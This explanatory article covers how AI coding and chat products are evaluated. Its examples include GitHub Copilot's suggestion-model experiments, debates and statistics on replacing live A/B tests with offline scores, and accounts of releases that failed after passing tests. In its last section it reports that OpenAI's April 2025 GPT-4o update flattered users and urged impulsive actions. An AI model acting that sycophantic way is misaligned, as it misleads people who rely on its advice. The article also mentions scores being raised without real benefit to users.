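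The team turned the faults it had found into the 19-case screening set and added corrected examples to the training data. A checkpoint from before reinforcement learning passed 13 of the 19 cases when the team tested it later, while the released first-phase model passed all 19. Part of that gain comes from selection, because the team used the same cases to choose the released model.

Internal use had also helped with the earlier model for distant edits. Duvvur, Mittal and Simmonds (2026), in *Building Long-Distance Next Edit Suggestions*, report that colleagues found the model jumped to other parts of the file too often. Its training data had too few examples in which the right choice was to stay put. After the team corrected this, a live experiment showed that users wrote 23% more code through next edit suggestions. However, they rejected distant suggestions more often than nearby ones,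 which showed that the first fix had not fully solved the problem.

### The first phase was faster, but was it as good?

The table shows percentage changes relative to each experiment's control group, with the half-width of the 95% interval. The first-phase control used the three old models. The second-phase control used the new first-phase model and the old completion model, so the effects of the two phases can't simply be added.

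| Measure | First phase | Second phase, model only | Second phase, model and editor changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to display | −6.77 ± 1.98 | −10.82 ± 1.59 | −11.00 ± 1.12 |
| Output tokens per response | −58.93 ± 1.54 | +19.62 ± 1.77 | +20.98 ± 1.43 |
| Accepted suggestions | −2.63 ± 9.35 | +2.92 ± 7.50 | +4.43 ± 7.41 |
| Dismissed suggestions | +16.00 ± 19.10 | +12.24 ± 12.20 | −10.06 ± 9.85 |
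| Characters kept after 30 seconds | +2.94 ± 9.08 | −13.27 ± 7.45 | −3.25 ± 5.67 |

In the first phase, suggestions appeared 6.77% sooner and the model wrote 58.93% fewer tokens. The old model for nearby edits rewrote a whole block of code, whereas the new one listed only the lines to change. One response could also contain several edits, which the editor stored and showed in turn without calling the model again.

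The evidence on quality is much weaker. No measure of quality or engagement became significantly worse, but the results are consistent with anything from a 3% fall to a 35% rise in dismissals, and with a fall of as much as 12% in accepted suggestions. This candidate would have failed the invented shop's rule, which requires the whole interval to stay within a 5% limit.

### Why the second phase needed changes to the editor

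The team began the second phase by switching off the separate completion model. Accepted suggestions fell by 22.45% (± 11.24) and characters kept after 30 seconds fell by 18.99% (± 11.73). The first-phase model could write completions, but not well enough to replace the model built for them.

More training on completions only partly solved the problem. Five of the next ten candidates still significantly reduced the number of characters kept after five minutes. GitHub had already tested nearly 30 versions of the next-edit model over the summer of 2025 without finding one good enough to replace the version in use.

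The last of the ten candidates looked better offline than the first-phase model. On the benchmark's multi-line tasks, its completed code passed the tests 82.3% of the time, up from 75.9%. It also did at least as well on the Simulation Tests. It failed one of the 19 screening cases by duplicating code, as did every second-phase checkpoint the team tested, but the team judged the harm to be limited. These tests compared the candidate with the first-phase model alone, while users had that model and the completion model together, so the tests couldn't show whether users would lose anything.

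With the new model alone, live users dismissed 12.24% more suggestions and kept 13.27% fewer characters. The team then tested the same model with four changes to the editor, and dismissals were 10.06% lower than in the control group.

Changing how the editor handled ignored suggestions had the largest effect on dismissals. The old editor removed an ignored suggestion when the cursor moved. With the new model, the suggestion stayed and could reappear in a different form, so the team changed the editor to prevent this. In a randomised comparison that kept the model and the other editor changes the same, this change reduced dismissals by 22.40% (± 8.87), but suggestions took 4.27% (± 1.15) longer to appear.

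The group of users with this change was also the treatment group in the main comparison. Together, the two results imply that without the change, these users would have dismissed about 16% more suggestions than the control group (0.899/0.776 ≈ 1.16). The change therefore seems to account for the whole reduction in dismissals. Tests of the model's outputs could not have predicted this effect, because the model was the same in both groups.

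In another editor experiment, the team stopped showing the start of a suggestion while the rest was still arriving, and accepted suggestions fell by 10.22% (± 5.44). Removing a 200-millisecond pause before showing stored suggestions made suggestions appear 8.90% (± 2.66) sooner on average, but did not significantly improve acceptance or the number of characters kept. The interval for the change in dismissals ran from an 11% fall to a 40% rise, and the team kept the pause.

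### How strong is the evidence for the release?

The 10.06% fall in dismissals is uncertain. Its p-value was 0.0453, but the team tested 12 measures, and a Bonferroni correction for that lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.004. The fall is not significant at that threshold, and neither is the 12.24% rise with the model alone (p = 0.0492). The reductions in delay remain significant, as does the 22.40% fall in dismissals from the change to ignored suggestions.

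The correction covers only the 12 measures in one experiment, not the 24 candidates. Gong and colleagues also measured the released models' effects in the same experiments they used to choose those models, which they acknowledge can inflate the effects.

In the second part of its series on the project, published in September 2026, the VS Code team reported "measurable improvements in user satisfaction". The evidence in the November report supports a weaker claim. The team surveyed about 200 active internal users who had the new model, and 25 replied. Three thought suggestions had improved, and the other 22 noticed no difference. All of them knew they were in an experiment, and they were comparing the new suggestions with their memory of the old ones.

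Paid Copilot users could use the combined model by December 1, 2026, according to VS Code's *Technical report on the unified GitHub Copilot inline suggestions model* (2026). Users still disagreed about how many suggestions they wanted, which an average can hide. The team responded by training the model to support low, medium and high settings for the frequency and size of its suggestions (Steenhoek and Abdullaev, *Tune GitHub Copilot Inline Suggestions with Configurable Eagerness*, 2026).

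### Did the offline scores match the live results?

The team stopped four of the 24 live experiments early, in most cases because interim results showed clear harm. For the other 20, Gong and colleagues compared offline scores with live results using rank correlations. A rank correlation is 1 if two measures put the candidates in the same order, −1 if the orders are opposite, and near 0 if the orders are unrelated.

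| Offline measure | Live measure | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| POE, ratio of acceptances to rejections | Dismissals | −0.71 | −0.45 |
| POE, rejection rate | Dismissals | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| POE, ratio of acceptances to rejections | Characters kept after 30 seconds | 0.06 | −0.55 |
| Simulation Tests, total score | Dismissals | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| Simulation Tests, total score | Accepted suggestions | 0.25 | 0.05 |
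| Augmented HumanEval, multi-line tasks | Characters kept after 30 seconds | 0.07 | 0.30 |
| Output View Kind, number of silent responses | Characters kept after 30 seconds | 0.24 | −0.31 |
| Qualitative Must-Haves, cases passed | Characters kept after 30 seconds | – | 0.13 |

POE gave the most encouraging results. In both phases, candidates with a better ratio of acceptances to rejections tended to cause fewer dismissals. But the ratio was a poor predictor of how much code users kept, and in the second phase users tended to keep less code from candidates with better ratios.

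The Simulation Tests had an even stronger relationship with dismissals, but candidates with higher scores tended to cause more of them, not fewer. Those candidates also showed users more suggestions, so a model may be able to raise its total score partly by suggesting more often. A team that chose candidates by this score alone might have ended up with a more annoying product. Most of the other relationships were weak or changed direction between phases. Results on the 19-case set hardly tracked the live averages, which is unsurprising for a test designed to catch a few specific faults.

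None of these correlations was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Most pairs of measures had only eight to ten experiments in each phase. Even without a correction, a rank correlation from ten experiments has to reach about 0.65 in either direction to be significant. The 95% interval for the correlation between the POE ratio and dismissals ran from −0.95 to −0.09 in the first phase and from −0.92 to 0.34 in the second.

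The experiments also differed in ways other than their offline scores. The two phases had different control groups, and candidates within a phase could have different editor settings or descend from different checkpoints. The live results were also noisy, which tends to make correlations look weaker than they are. The team ran live experiments only on candidates it had already selected, so the data can't show how users would have reacted to the checkpoints that failed the earlier tests.

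## Can offline scores replace a live experiment?

An offline test takes hours and a live experiment can take weeks, so a team that trusted its offline scores could try far more ideas. The people who build and sell tools for these tests disagree about how much to trust the scores.

### Three positions

Li and Goyal (2025), in *A/B testing can't keep up with AI*, argue that teams should use offline tests wherever they can. They write for Braintrust, which sells tools for offline testing. In their view, A/B tests suit products where each new version takes a lot of design and engineering work, so a company has only a few to compare. A language model can write 20 versions of a prompt almost at once. The invented shop could not try that many on customers, because detecting a two-point rise in resolved tickets requires about 9,600 customers per group. Testing 20 new prompts against the current one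 would require about 200,000 customers, or 200 days of traffic.

There is good reason to discard most versions offline, but the prompt with the highest score may not be the best one for customers. Li and Goyal accept that teams still need A/B tests for some questions, such as how users react to a slower model. One of their examples, a sign-up process that updates itself every 30 minutes using feedback from real users, also depends on live data.

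Raindrop, which sells monitoring tools, argues in its reply, *Thoughts on Evals*, that a test set becomes a list of known problems because developers often add a case after they have found a failure. It recommends about 100 cases to catch those problems, followed by a release to a small share of users. It also quotes an engineer at Replit, which makes a coding agent, who argues that test sets always lag behind what users do and that live tests are more likely to reach rare requests. Internal use can also reveal faults that benchmarks and live averages miss, as it did with GitHub Copilot's misplaced insertions.

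Raindrop claims that live comparisons give answers within hours, but this depends on traffic. A test on 1% of users would reach 10,000 people a day for a product with a million daily users, but only ten a day at the shop.

Part of this dispute is about what counts as an eval. Husain, answering questions from the course he teaches with Shankar, compared evaluation to debugging, which developers do as a normal part of their work without budgeting for it separately. Willison quoted him in *Frequently Asked Questions (And Answers) About AI Evals* in July 2025, before the exchange between the two companies. On this view, reading live users' traces to diagnose failures is evaluation too. Raindrop even describes its approach as essentially the error analysis that Husain recommends.

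Spotify takes a third position, in which teams use offline tests to choose candidates and live experiments to check them. For example, if a team builds a grader that flags recommendations that don't suit the listener, it can use the grader to confirm that a fix has reduced their number. But only an experiment can establish whether listeners who get the better recommendations stay with the service longer. Spotify doesn't rule out that offline tests might one day be good enough to replace some experiments, and a team that keeps comparing the two would notice if they became so.

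### What a team would have to know

In October 2026, Schultzberg, who works at Spotify, set out what a team needs to know before it can safely skip a live experiment. His unit of analysis is the change, not the individual reply or user. Each change has an offline effect, the difference it makes to the score on a test set, and an online effect, the difference it makes to an outcome among real users. For a new change, the team knows the approximate offline effect and wants to predict the online one. It can learn to do this only from comparable past changes for which it measured both.

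Agreement between a grader and people doesn't show whether offline scores can replace a live experiment. Suppose the shop's policy grader agreed with human experts on every reply, and the team had tested four changes. The results that follow are invented.

| Change | Offline effect (policy score) | Online effect (tickets resolved) |
|---|---|---|
| Quotes the policy in every refusal | +6 points | 0.0 points |
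| Lists every condition in every reply | +4 points | −0.7 points |
| Corrects the returns period for sale items | +3 points | +0.5 points |
| Looks up order details before asking for them | 0 points | +1.8 points |

The grader judged every reply correctly, yet the changes with larger offline gains tended to do worse with customers. Most customers with unresolved tickets had received accurate replies but had been asked too many questions, which the policy grader doesn't measure.

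Schultzberg calls his requirement trial-level surrogacy. The term comes from medicine, where a surrogate is a measurement that stands in for the outcome doctors care about, and "trial-level" refers to whole clinical trials. A biological marker may be higher in patients who live longer, but a drug that raises the marker doesn't necessarily help patients live longer.

Even a causal link between the surrogate and user outcomes in every experiment would not be enough to replace a live test. In one of Schultzberg's mathematical examples, each change affects users only through the surrogate, but a higher surrogate value helps users in half the experiments and harms them in the other half. The size of the surrogate's gain therefore can't be used to predict whether a new change will help. A benchmark that ranks very different models correctly may be no more useful, because the team usually has to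 choose between two similar prompts.

### How noise can hide a relationship

A team that plots its past offline effects against its past online effects may see no clear pattern even if the true effects are closely related. The plotted effects are estimates, and the noise in both sets weakens the observed correlation.

Schultzberg works through an example with a support assistant and 200 past changes. The true offline effects have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and the noise in measuring them has a standard deviation of 1 point. Reliability is the share of the variance in the measurements that comes from real differences, so the offline reliability is 2²/(2² + 1²), or 0.8. The true online effects and the noise in measuring them each have a standard deviation of 0.3 points, so the online reliability is 0.3²/(0.3² + 0.3²), or 0.5.

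Suppose the true offline effects explain 60% of the variance in the true online effects. The team would observe:

0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24

Schultzberg warns in *When Can You Ship on Offline Evals Alone?*, a shorter account for engineers, that ignoring the noise can make a strong relationship look weak. Subtracting the average noise variance from the observed variance of each set of measurements before calculating the correlation corrects this. In the example, the observed variances of 5 and 0.18 become 4 and 0.09, and the estimate returns to 60%.

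The correction removes most of the bias, but the corrected estimate is still uncertain. In simulations with 200 past changes, a true explained variance of 50% and noise as large as the real differences, the uncorrected estimate was 37 percentage points too low on average. The corrected estimate was 3 points too high on average, but its typical error was about 17 points.

### A rule for shipping, testing or rejecting

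Once the team knows the relationship, it can calculate how likely a new change is to help. Schultzberg's rule is to ship the change without a live experiment if the chance that it helps is at least 90%, reject it if that chance is at most 10%, and run an A/B test otherwise. A team can choose stricter or looser limits.

Let x be the measured offline effect of the new change. From past changes, the team knows the average true offline and online effects (m₁ and m₂), their variances (V₁ and V₂) and the covariance between them (c). If e is the standard error of x, and A = V₁ + e², then:

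predicted online effect = m₂ + (c/A)(x − m₁)

variance around that prediction: v = V₂ − c²/A

A noisier offline test makes A larger. This flattens the slope c/A, so the prediction stays closer to the average of past changes. The team ships a change if x is at least:

m₁ + (z√v − m₂) × A/c

For a 10% risk, z is 1.28. To get the limit for rejection, the team replaces z with −z.

In the example, the average past change raised the offline score by 0.5 points and the share of tickets resolved by 0.05 points. The standard error of a new offline effect is 1 point, so A is 5. The covariance is about 0.465 and √v is about 0.216. The threshold for shipping is therefore 0.5 + (1.28 × 0.216 − 0.05) × 5/0.465, or 2.94 points, and the threshold for rejection is −3.02 points. About 14% of changes score high enough to ship and 6% score low enough to reject, so about 80% still need a live experiment.

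The 10% limit applies to a change that barely passes. Most shipped changes score higher, so on average about 5% of them fail to help.

The number of experiments a team can skip depends heavily on the strength of the relationship:

| Online variance explained | Ship above | Changes shipped | Changes rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4.84 points | 2.6% | 0.4% |
| 60% | 2.94 points | 13.7% | 5.8% |
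| 90% | 1.85 points | 27.3% | 16.0% |

Even when offline effects explain 90% of the variance, more than half of all changes still need a live experiment.

The precision of the new test matters too. The shop's earlier comparison found a gain of 4 points on 200 cases, with a standard error of about 2.2 points. If Schultzberg's other numbers applied to the shop, there would be about an 18% chance that this change didn't help customers, so the team would have to run the experiment. Testing about 1,000 cases would reduce the standard error to 1 point. The same gain would then leave only a 4% chance that the change didn't help, and the team could ship it.

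Collecting the past results would be much harder. To measure a resolution rate of about 60% with a standard error of 0.3 points, an experiment needs roughly 53,000 customers per group. At 1,000 new customers a day, each experiment would take the shop more than three months, and running 200 of them one after another would take about 58 years. Only a company with far more traffic could build such a record.

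### How the rule can fail

The most demanding assumption is that past changes and the next one belong to the same population. Suppose a company's records contain small prompt edits, which barely affect offline or online scores, and model upgrades, which raise both. Across all records, larger offline gains will go with larger online gains. But among the prompt edits alone, offline gains may not predict online gains at all.

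Schultzberg constructs an extreme case in which offline effects explain none of the variance within either of two groups but 81% when the groups are combined. In a more realistic simulation, they explained 72% in one group and 2% in the other. Under a rule fitted to the combined records, with a 5% risk limit, 9.8% of the changes in the second group shipped, and 10.6% of those failed to help. Under a rule fitted to the second group alone, all of that group's changes would have gone to an experiment. Teams should therefore define the groups before they look at the relationship, but this is not always possible because the groups may be hidden. When one change in five came from an unrecognised group with a weaker relationship, 26% of shipped changes failed to help, against a limit of 10%.

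The rule also assumes that the errors in the offline and online measurements are unrelated. If a team grades the same conversations that it uses to measure the online effect, an unusually easy batch of tickets can raise both measurements. With a correlation of 0.5 between the errors, a true explained variance of 60% appeared to be 98%, and 11.6% of shipped changes failed to help. The grader must also be equally accurate on the old and new versions.

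Schultzberg assumes that the true effects follow a normal distribution. Moderate departures from this, such as more frequent extreme effects, did little harm in the simulations.

Spotify's own advice can cause another problem, because a company that runs experiments only on changes that did well offline has no experimental results for the rest. The noise correction may then subtract too much. In one example, it gave an explained variance of 100% when the true figure was 60%. A company can correct for this if it knows the exact rule it used to choose the changes, but many choices depend partly on judgement.

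Even if every assumption holds, the team must estimate the relationship from limited data. Schultzberg simulated this with a 5% limit on the risk of shipping a change that doesn't help.

| Past changes | Average share of shipped changes that failed to help | Chance that a team's rule exceeded the 5% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.3% | 20% |
| 200 | 3.0% | 13% |
| 400 | 2.7% | 6% |

The average risk was below the limit, but some teams had unrepresentative past data by chance, and in the worst case 16.8% of the changes they shipped failed to help. The simulations also assumed that each new change was a fresh draw from the population. A developer who keeps editing a prompt until it just passes the threshold will ship many borderline changes, so the average risk will move closer to the limit.

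The rule covers only one outcome, so a team would need separate evidence for each guardrail metric.

### Why the team still needs random audits

Once a team starts using the rule, it stops measuring the online effects of the changes it ships without a test. In the example, new experiments cover only changes that score between −3.02 and 2.94 points. Developers may find ways to raise the grader's scores without helping customers, perhaps by adding reassuring phrases. The largest offline gains would then stop producing online gains, while experiments on changes in the middle might give almost the same results as before.

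Schultzberg simulated such a failure. After it began, the simulated company shipped about 19 of every 150 proposed changes without an experiment, and 31% of those did not help, compared with the promised maximum of 10%. Monitoring the remaining A/B tests detected the problem in only 1.7% of runs.

The remedy is to run live experiments on a random sample of the changes that pass the rule. When the simulated company audited 40% of passing changes in this way, it detected the failure in 96% of runs, typically after three or four rounds of proposed changes. Audits need not delay a release, because the company could release an audited change straight away and keep a small group of users on the old version. But 40% audits reduce the share of changes that avoid an experiment in the main example from about 20% to 14%.

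### What past experiments show

Five studies have compared offline judgements with live results, on very different products.

| Product | What changed | Offline measure | Live outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upworthy, a news site | Headlines | A model's rating of how clear each headline was | Clicks |
| Commercial websites | Page designs | A model's choice between two screenshots | The A/B test's winner |
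| Nubank's card-delivery assistant | Prompts, tools and models | Failure rates from model graders | Customer satisfaction and self-service |
| Meta's assistant | Models and prompts | A predicted chance of the user returning, combined with other data | Engagement over seven days |
| Kuaishou's shopping recommendations | Recommendation strategies | A model's score for the proposed strategy | The main business metric |

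### Headlines and web pages

Schultzberg tried his rule on a public archive of Upworthy's experiments, taking one headline change from each of 183 tests. GPT-4o-mini rated each headline five times, from 0 to 100, for how clearly it described what readers would get. After correction, the offline effects explained only 2.3% of the variance in clicks. Noise can't account for this weak result, because both measures were fairly reliable (0.93 offline and 0.74 online). Under the rule, a headline would have to gain 134 points on the 100-point scale to ship without a test, so every change went to an experiment.

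This result is weak evidence against offline tests in general. Schultzberg asked the grader about clarity, but a headline can attract clicks by leaving out information. It mainly shows that the rule sends changes to an experiment when the grader measures the wrong thing.

In *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, Dooskin (2026) asked Gemini 3 Flash directly which version would win in each of 330 real A/B tests from an agency's case library. Dooskin showed the model screenshots of each pair and collected 16 to 20 votes per pair, having fixed the hypotheses and decision rules before collecting the main predictions. Dooskin works at Squoosh, a company that sells assessments of web pages.

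The catalogue was unrepresentative because agencies like to show off their successes. The new version had won 76% of the tests with a recorded winner, whereas only about 10% to 20% of new designs win at companies with mature testing programmes. Someone who always picked the new version would be right 76% of the time, so Dooskin used kappa instead of raw accuracy. The model's kappa was 0.14, slightly better than guessing.

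Many of the recorded winners were also doubtful, because 44% of the tests had not reached statistical significance when Dooskin recalculated the results. On the 150 tests that had reached it, the model's kappa was 0.11, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.26. The model agreed more often with the doubtful winners, perhaps because its choices reflected the same ideas about good design as those of the people who had picked them.

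A larger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did no better. In a separate exercise, 15 human experts agreed with one another fairly well (a kappa of 0.53) but predicted the real outcomes no better than chance.

Letting the model decline to answer seemed to help at first. When it answered only the half or so of tests where its votes agreed most, kappa on the significant results rose to 0.31. Dooskin had tried several cut-offs, however, so this could be partly luck. The company then tested a stricter cut-off on new cases, with the model answering only when its votes were unanimous. It answered 33 and got 76% right, with a kappa of −0.10. Always choosing the new version would have got 94% right, so 76% would have looked impressive only to someone who didn't know the base rate. The test produced too few answers to settle whether the method works.

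### Assistants and recommendation systems

The results for assistants are more encouraging. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) studied an assistant that answers questions about card deliveries at the bank Nubank. The first version could only search help articles or transfer the customer to an employee. Ten later versions added features such as tracking deliveries and ordering replacement cards.

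Versions in which the model graders found fewer failures tended to satisfy customers more. The two best versions reduced the average failure rate by 20 to 25 points and raised a satisfaction measure, based on whether customers would recommend the service, by 37 points. A version with almost no offline gain had almost no gain in satisfaction. The share of customers who resolved their problem without an employee also rose, by 29 points in the main result. This matters because an assistant can raise its satisfaction score by passing difficult customers to employees.

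Gupta and colleagues call the correlation strong but give no coefficient. It is based on only ten versions, and most of them built on earlier ones, so they are not independent. The team had also used the grader scores to exclude unpromising versions, so nobody knows whether those would have failed. The baseline was so limited that almost any test should have detected the improvement. The study gives good evidence that graders can guide the early development of an assistant, but little evidence that their scores can show which of two polished prompts is better.

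Results from Nubank's other assistants suggest that the link between grader failures and satisfaction differs between products, so a team that learned it from one would make poor predictions for another. For the debt assistant, grader failures fell by only 3.5 points while satisfaction rose by 40. For the credit-limit assistant, two kinds of failure fell by 15 and 11 points, but satisfaction rose by only 4.5. The assistants had different graders, so their failures are not equivalent.

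Li and colleagues used much more data, with 489 comparisons from 27 experiments on Meta's assistant. They trained a classifier to predict, from a conversation, whether the user would return within six hours. They ran each candidate version on 4,832 fixed examples and compared its average classifier score with the current version's. A formula fitted to earlier experiments combined this difference with a few other facts, including whether the candidate's model belonged to a more or less capable tier. The team fixed the formula before the experiments used in the main test.

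That test covered 113 comparisons from eight later experiments. The formula predicted a clear effect in 75 of the comparisons. The experiments confirmed 58 of these predictions, left 17 unresolved and contradicted none. The formula also missed ten clear effects. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed effects and unconfirmed predictions, was 81%. The classifier alone scored 34% and predicted the wrong direction 31 times.

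All 31 of those mistakes came from comparisons between models in different tiers, and the information about tiers corrected them. Among the 78 comparisons within a tier, the formula scored 67% and the classifier 63%, a difference that could be chance. These comparisons matter most to a team editing a prompt. A score of 67% is still useful for deciding what to test first, which is how Li and colleagues recommend using it.

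They also compared the formula with five other offline graders in use at Meta, on 157 comparisons. The formula scored 72% and the best of the five scored 47%, although two of the five graders' scores were approximate. The formula's advantage is plausible, because its classifier was trained on behaviour close to the online outcome. But that outcome is engagement, and a user may come back within six hours because the first answer was wrong.

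Longer test conversations may help too. In an exploratory analysis, 1,000 single replies gave an F1 score of 68%, while continuing 250 conversations for three simulated turns gave 80% with the same number of classifier calls. The researchers chose the best settings on the same data that produced these scores, and the gain on a broader set was uncertain.

Jiang, Xia and colleagues (2026) also found in *A/B Agent* that offline scores tracked live results. At Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform, a model scored proposed strategies for recommending products. Its scores for technical correctness had a correlation of 0.742 with the results of live experiments. About 88% of the time, a strategy that had succeeded online would outscore one that had failed.

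The correlation of 0.742 for correctness means that score explains about 55% of the variance. Correctness had the highest correlation of the four separate criteria for which the paper reports one. The overall score had a correlation of 0.668, which explains about 45% of the variance. The paper doesn't give the number of strategies behind these figures, so their uncertainty is unknown. Successful strategies averaged 7.3 for correctness and unsuccessful ones 3.3, so the model may mostly have been separating sound proposals from badly flawed ones. It also scored plans for a recommendation system, not an assistant's replies.

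### Why the results differ

A kappa of 0.14, an F1 score of 81% and a correlation of 0.742 measure different things, so they can't be ranked. Still, predictions were often right for assistants and recommendation strategies but close to useless for headlines and web pages.

The size of the changes probably accounts for part of this. Suppose the link between offline and online effects and the other influences on the online effects are the same as in Schultzberg's example, but the changes are half as large, so the true offline effects have a standard deviation of 1 point instead of 2. The offline effects then explain 27% of the online variance instead of 60%. If the changes are twice as large, they explain 86%. Nubank gave its assistant new abilities, and Meta's formula did best when the models differed in capability. A new headline or a reworded prompt is a much smaller change.

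It also matters how closely the grader's criteria relate to the live outcome. Nubank's graders looked for failures that would annoy someone waiting for a card, such as leaving out a delivery check. Meta trained its classifier on users' return visits. The Upworthy grader rated clarity, which may have little to do with clicks, and a screenshot gives a model little information about a website's prices, visitors or competitors. The same offline test can also predict one outcome and miss another. GitHub Copilot's benchmarks, for example, predicted dismissals but not retained code.

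The choice of which versions to test could weaken or strengthen the correlation between offline scores and live results. If a company runs experiments only on promising changes, the tested changes are more alike, which usually weakens the correlation. But in a long series of versions, each built to fix failures found by the graders, offline scores and customer satisfaction both rise as the product matures, which can make the correlation look stronger.

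None of the five studies followed a team that shipped small changes on offline scores alone and then measured how many had helped, which is the evidence the first position needs. For now, the evidence supports using offline tests to choose candidates for live experiments. It supports skipping the experiment only at companies that have many comparable past results and keep auditing.

The shop can still start a useful record by noting each experiment's type of change, both effects and their standard errors. It should also write down its prediction before any customer sees the new version, as Meta's team did by fixing its formula in advance. A few dozen entries won't justify skipping experiments, but they may show that the policy grader's scores are unrelated to whether customers get their problems solved.

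## Why have releases that passed their tests still gone wrong?

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, days after releasing it, because the new version flattered users. The update had done well in offline tests and in a live experiment. Anthropic has since published two accounts of quality problems that its tests missed.

### The GPT-4o update

The update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, details remembered from earlier conversations and more recent data. One change used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward in training. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (excessive flattery and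 agreement). Besides praising users, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

Before the release, OpenAI ran offline tests of maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, and the results mostly looked good. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published guidelines for its models discouraged it. In a small A/B test, users seemed to like the new version, judging by ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. But some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They didn't name sycophancy, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style.

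OpenAI had to weigh good numbers against a vague objection, and it released the update because the users who had tried it responded well. The release finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, user feedback and internal monitoring had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so the update could reach a great many people within a few days.

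The A/B test was a weak check because it relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, and OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn them. Good ratings may have shown only that the training had worked. Someone who asks about a bad business plan may well prefer the answer that praises it.

OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and allow problems with behaviour to block a release even when the A/B results were good. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight and to let volunteers try some models early.

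### Three faults in Anthropic's servers

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025, describes faults in the systems that run its Claude models. On August 5, 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 began going to servers set up for much longer inputs. On August 29, a routine change to how Anthropic spread work across its servers made the problem much worse, and in the worst hour, on August 31, 16% of requests went to the wrong servers. Follow-up messages tended to return to the same server, so some users were affected much more than others. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message sent to the wrong servers.

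Two more faults appeared in late August. A configuration error occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, or obvious syntax errors into code. New code for choosing each token also exposed a bug in a compiler, the program that translates code for the hardware. The bug sometimes removed the most probable token from consideration. It depended on details such as the batch size, and could disappear when engineers switched on their debugging tools. An old workaround had hidden the bug until Anthropic removed the workaround, believing it had fixed the cause.

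Anthropic normally checks such changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and a release to a small group of users. The evaluations didn't detect the damage, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Users began complaining in early August, but at first Anthropic couldn't distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. When complaints rose sharply on August 29, nobody immediately connected the increase with that day's routine change.

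Anthropic corrected the faults on its own platform during the first half of September. It developed evaluations that were better at telling working systems from broken ones and said it would run quality tests continuously on the servers that customers use. It also added a check for unexpected characters to its release process.

### Three changes to Claude Code

The problems in Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, came from changes to the product around the model.

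| Change in 2026 | Results before release | What users met | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 4: less reasoning by default | Slightly worse results, much shorter waits | A less capable agent | Reversed April 7 |
| March 26: removal of old reasoning after an idle hour | Passed code reviews, automated tests and internal use | A forgetful, repetitive agent | Fixed April 10 |
| April 16: word limits in the system prompt | No losses in several weeks of testing | Worse code | Reversed April 20 |

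In the March 4 case, the tests had correctly shown a small loss of quality and a large gain in speed. Anthropic misjudged which of these its users cared about more. Most users stayed on the new default even after Anthropic made the setting easier to find, so a team that looked only at users' settings might have concluded that they were happy.

The March 26 change was meant to make resuming an old session cheaper. Claude Code keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that the model can refer to its reasons for each edit. The software was supposed to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour, but it kept clearing it at every turn for the rest of the session. As a result, the agent kept working with less and less record of why it had started the work.

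Two unrelated experiments made this bug hard for Anthropic's staff to reproduce. One ran only inside the company, and the other changed how the product displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Finding the cause took more than a week. Anthropic later gave its automated reviewer the faulty code, along with the other code needed to understand it. The reviewer found the bug when it ran on Opus 4.7 but not on Opus 4.6.

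The April 16 prompt told the model to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and no more than 100 in its final reply, unless the task needed more detail. After the complaints, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each, using a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic doesn't say how many evaluations it ran or how uncertain the result was, and if it ran enough of them, one would probably show a drop by chance. The similar result on two models makes chance less likely. In any case, removing one line took little effort, so Anthropic didn't need strong evidence to do it.

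The three changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general and inconsistent decline. Fortune (2026) reported that several heavy users said they had cancelled their subscriptions, and that a senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD had called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". Anthropic said that more of its staff would use the exact version customers have. The company said it would also run a broad set of tests on each model for every system prompt change, and more gradually release changes that might reduce quality.

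### What could have caught these faults?

Published failures are a selected sample, because companies have little reason to describe releases they held back after failed tests and can't describe faults that nobody noticed. The three accounts come from only two companies, each explaining its own mistakes after users had complained. They don't show how often tested releases fail or which causes are most common, and they probably overrepresent faults that annoy people.

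Two of the faults needed tests that nobody had included. For sycophancy, OpenAI could have written 100 requests for advice on flawed plans and checked whether the model pointed out the flaw. It would also have needed some sound plans, so that a model that criticised everything would fail. Writing the cases and checking a model grader against human labels might take experts a few days. The Claude Code bug needed an ordinary software test that moves a simulated clock forward by an hour, sends three messages and asserts that the reasoning from the first is still there at the third. With a mock, it would cost almost nothing to run. But it is hard to think of such a test beforehand, because error analysis finds only failures that have already happened.

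A larger A/B test of the GPT-4o update with the same measures would have estimated users' approval more precisely, but it would not have revealed the flattery. OpenAI could have graded a sample of conversations from both groups for flattery and used the result as a guardrail metric. That would have required perhaps a few thousand grader calls, plus human labels to check that the grader wasn't biased toward flattering replies.

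Tests can also miss a fault because they run on a different system from the one customers use. No test on a correctly configured server would have revealed that real requests were going to the wrong server. Sending test cases through the production system fixes this but requires extra model calls. Internal use can miss faults for the same reason. Microsoft's staff found Copilot's misplaced insertions because they were using the model under test, whereas many of Anthropic's staff were using a version of Claude Code that customers didn't have. But staff who switch to the public version will find fewer faults in features still in development.

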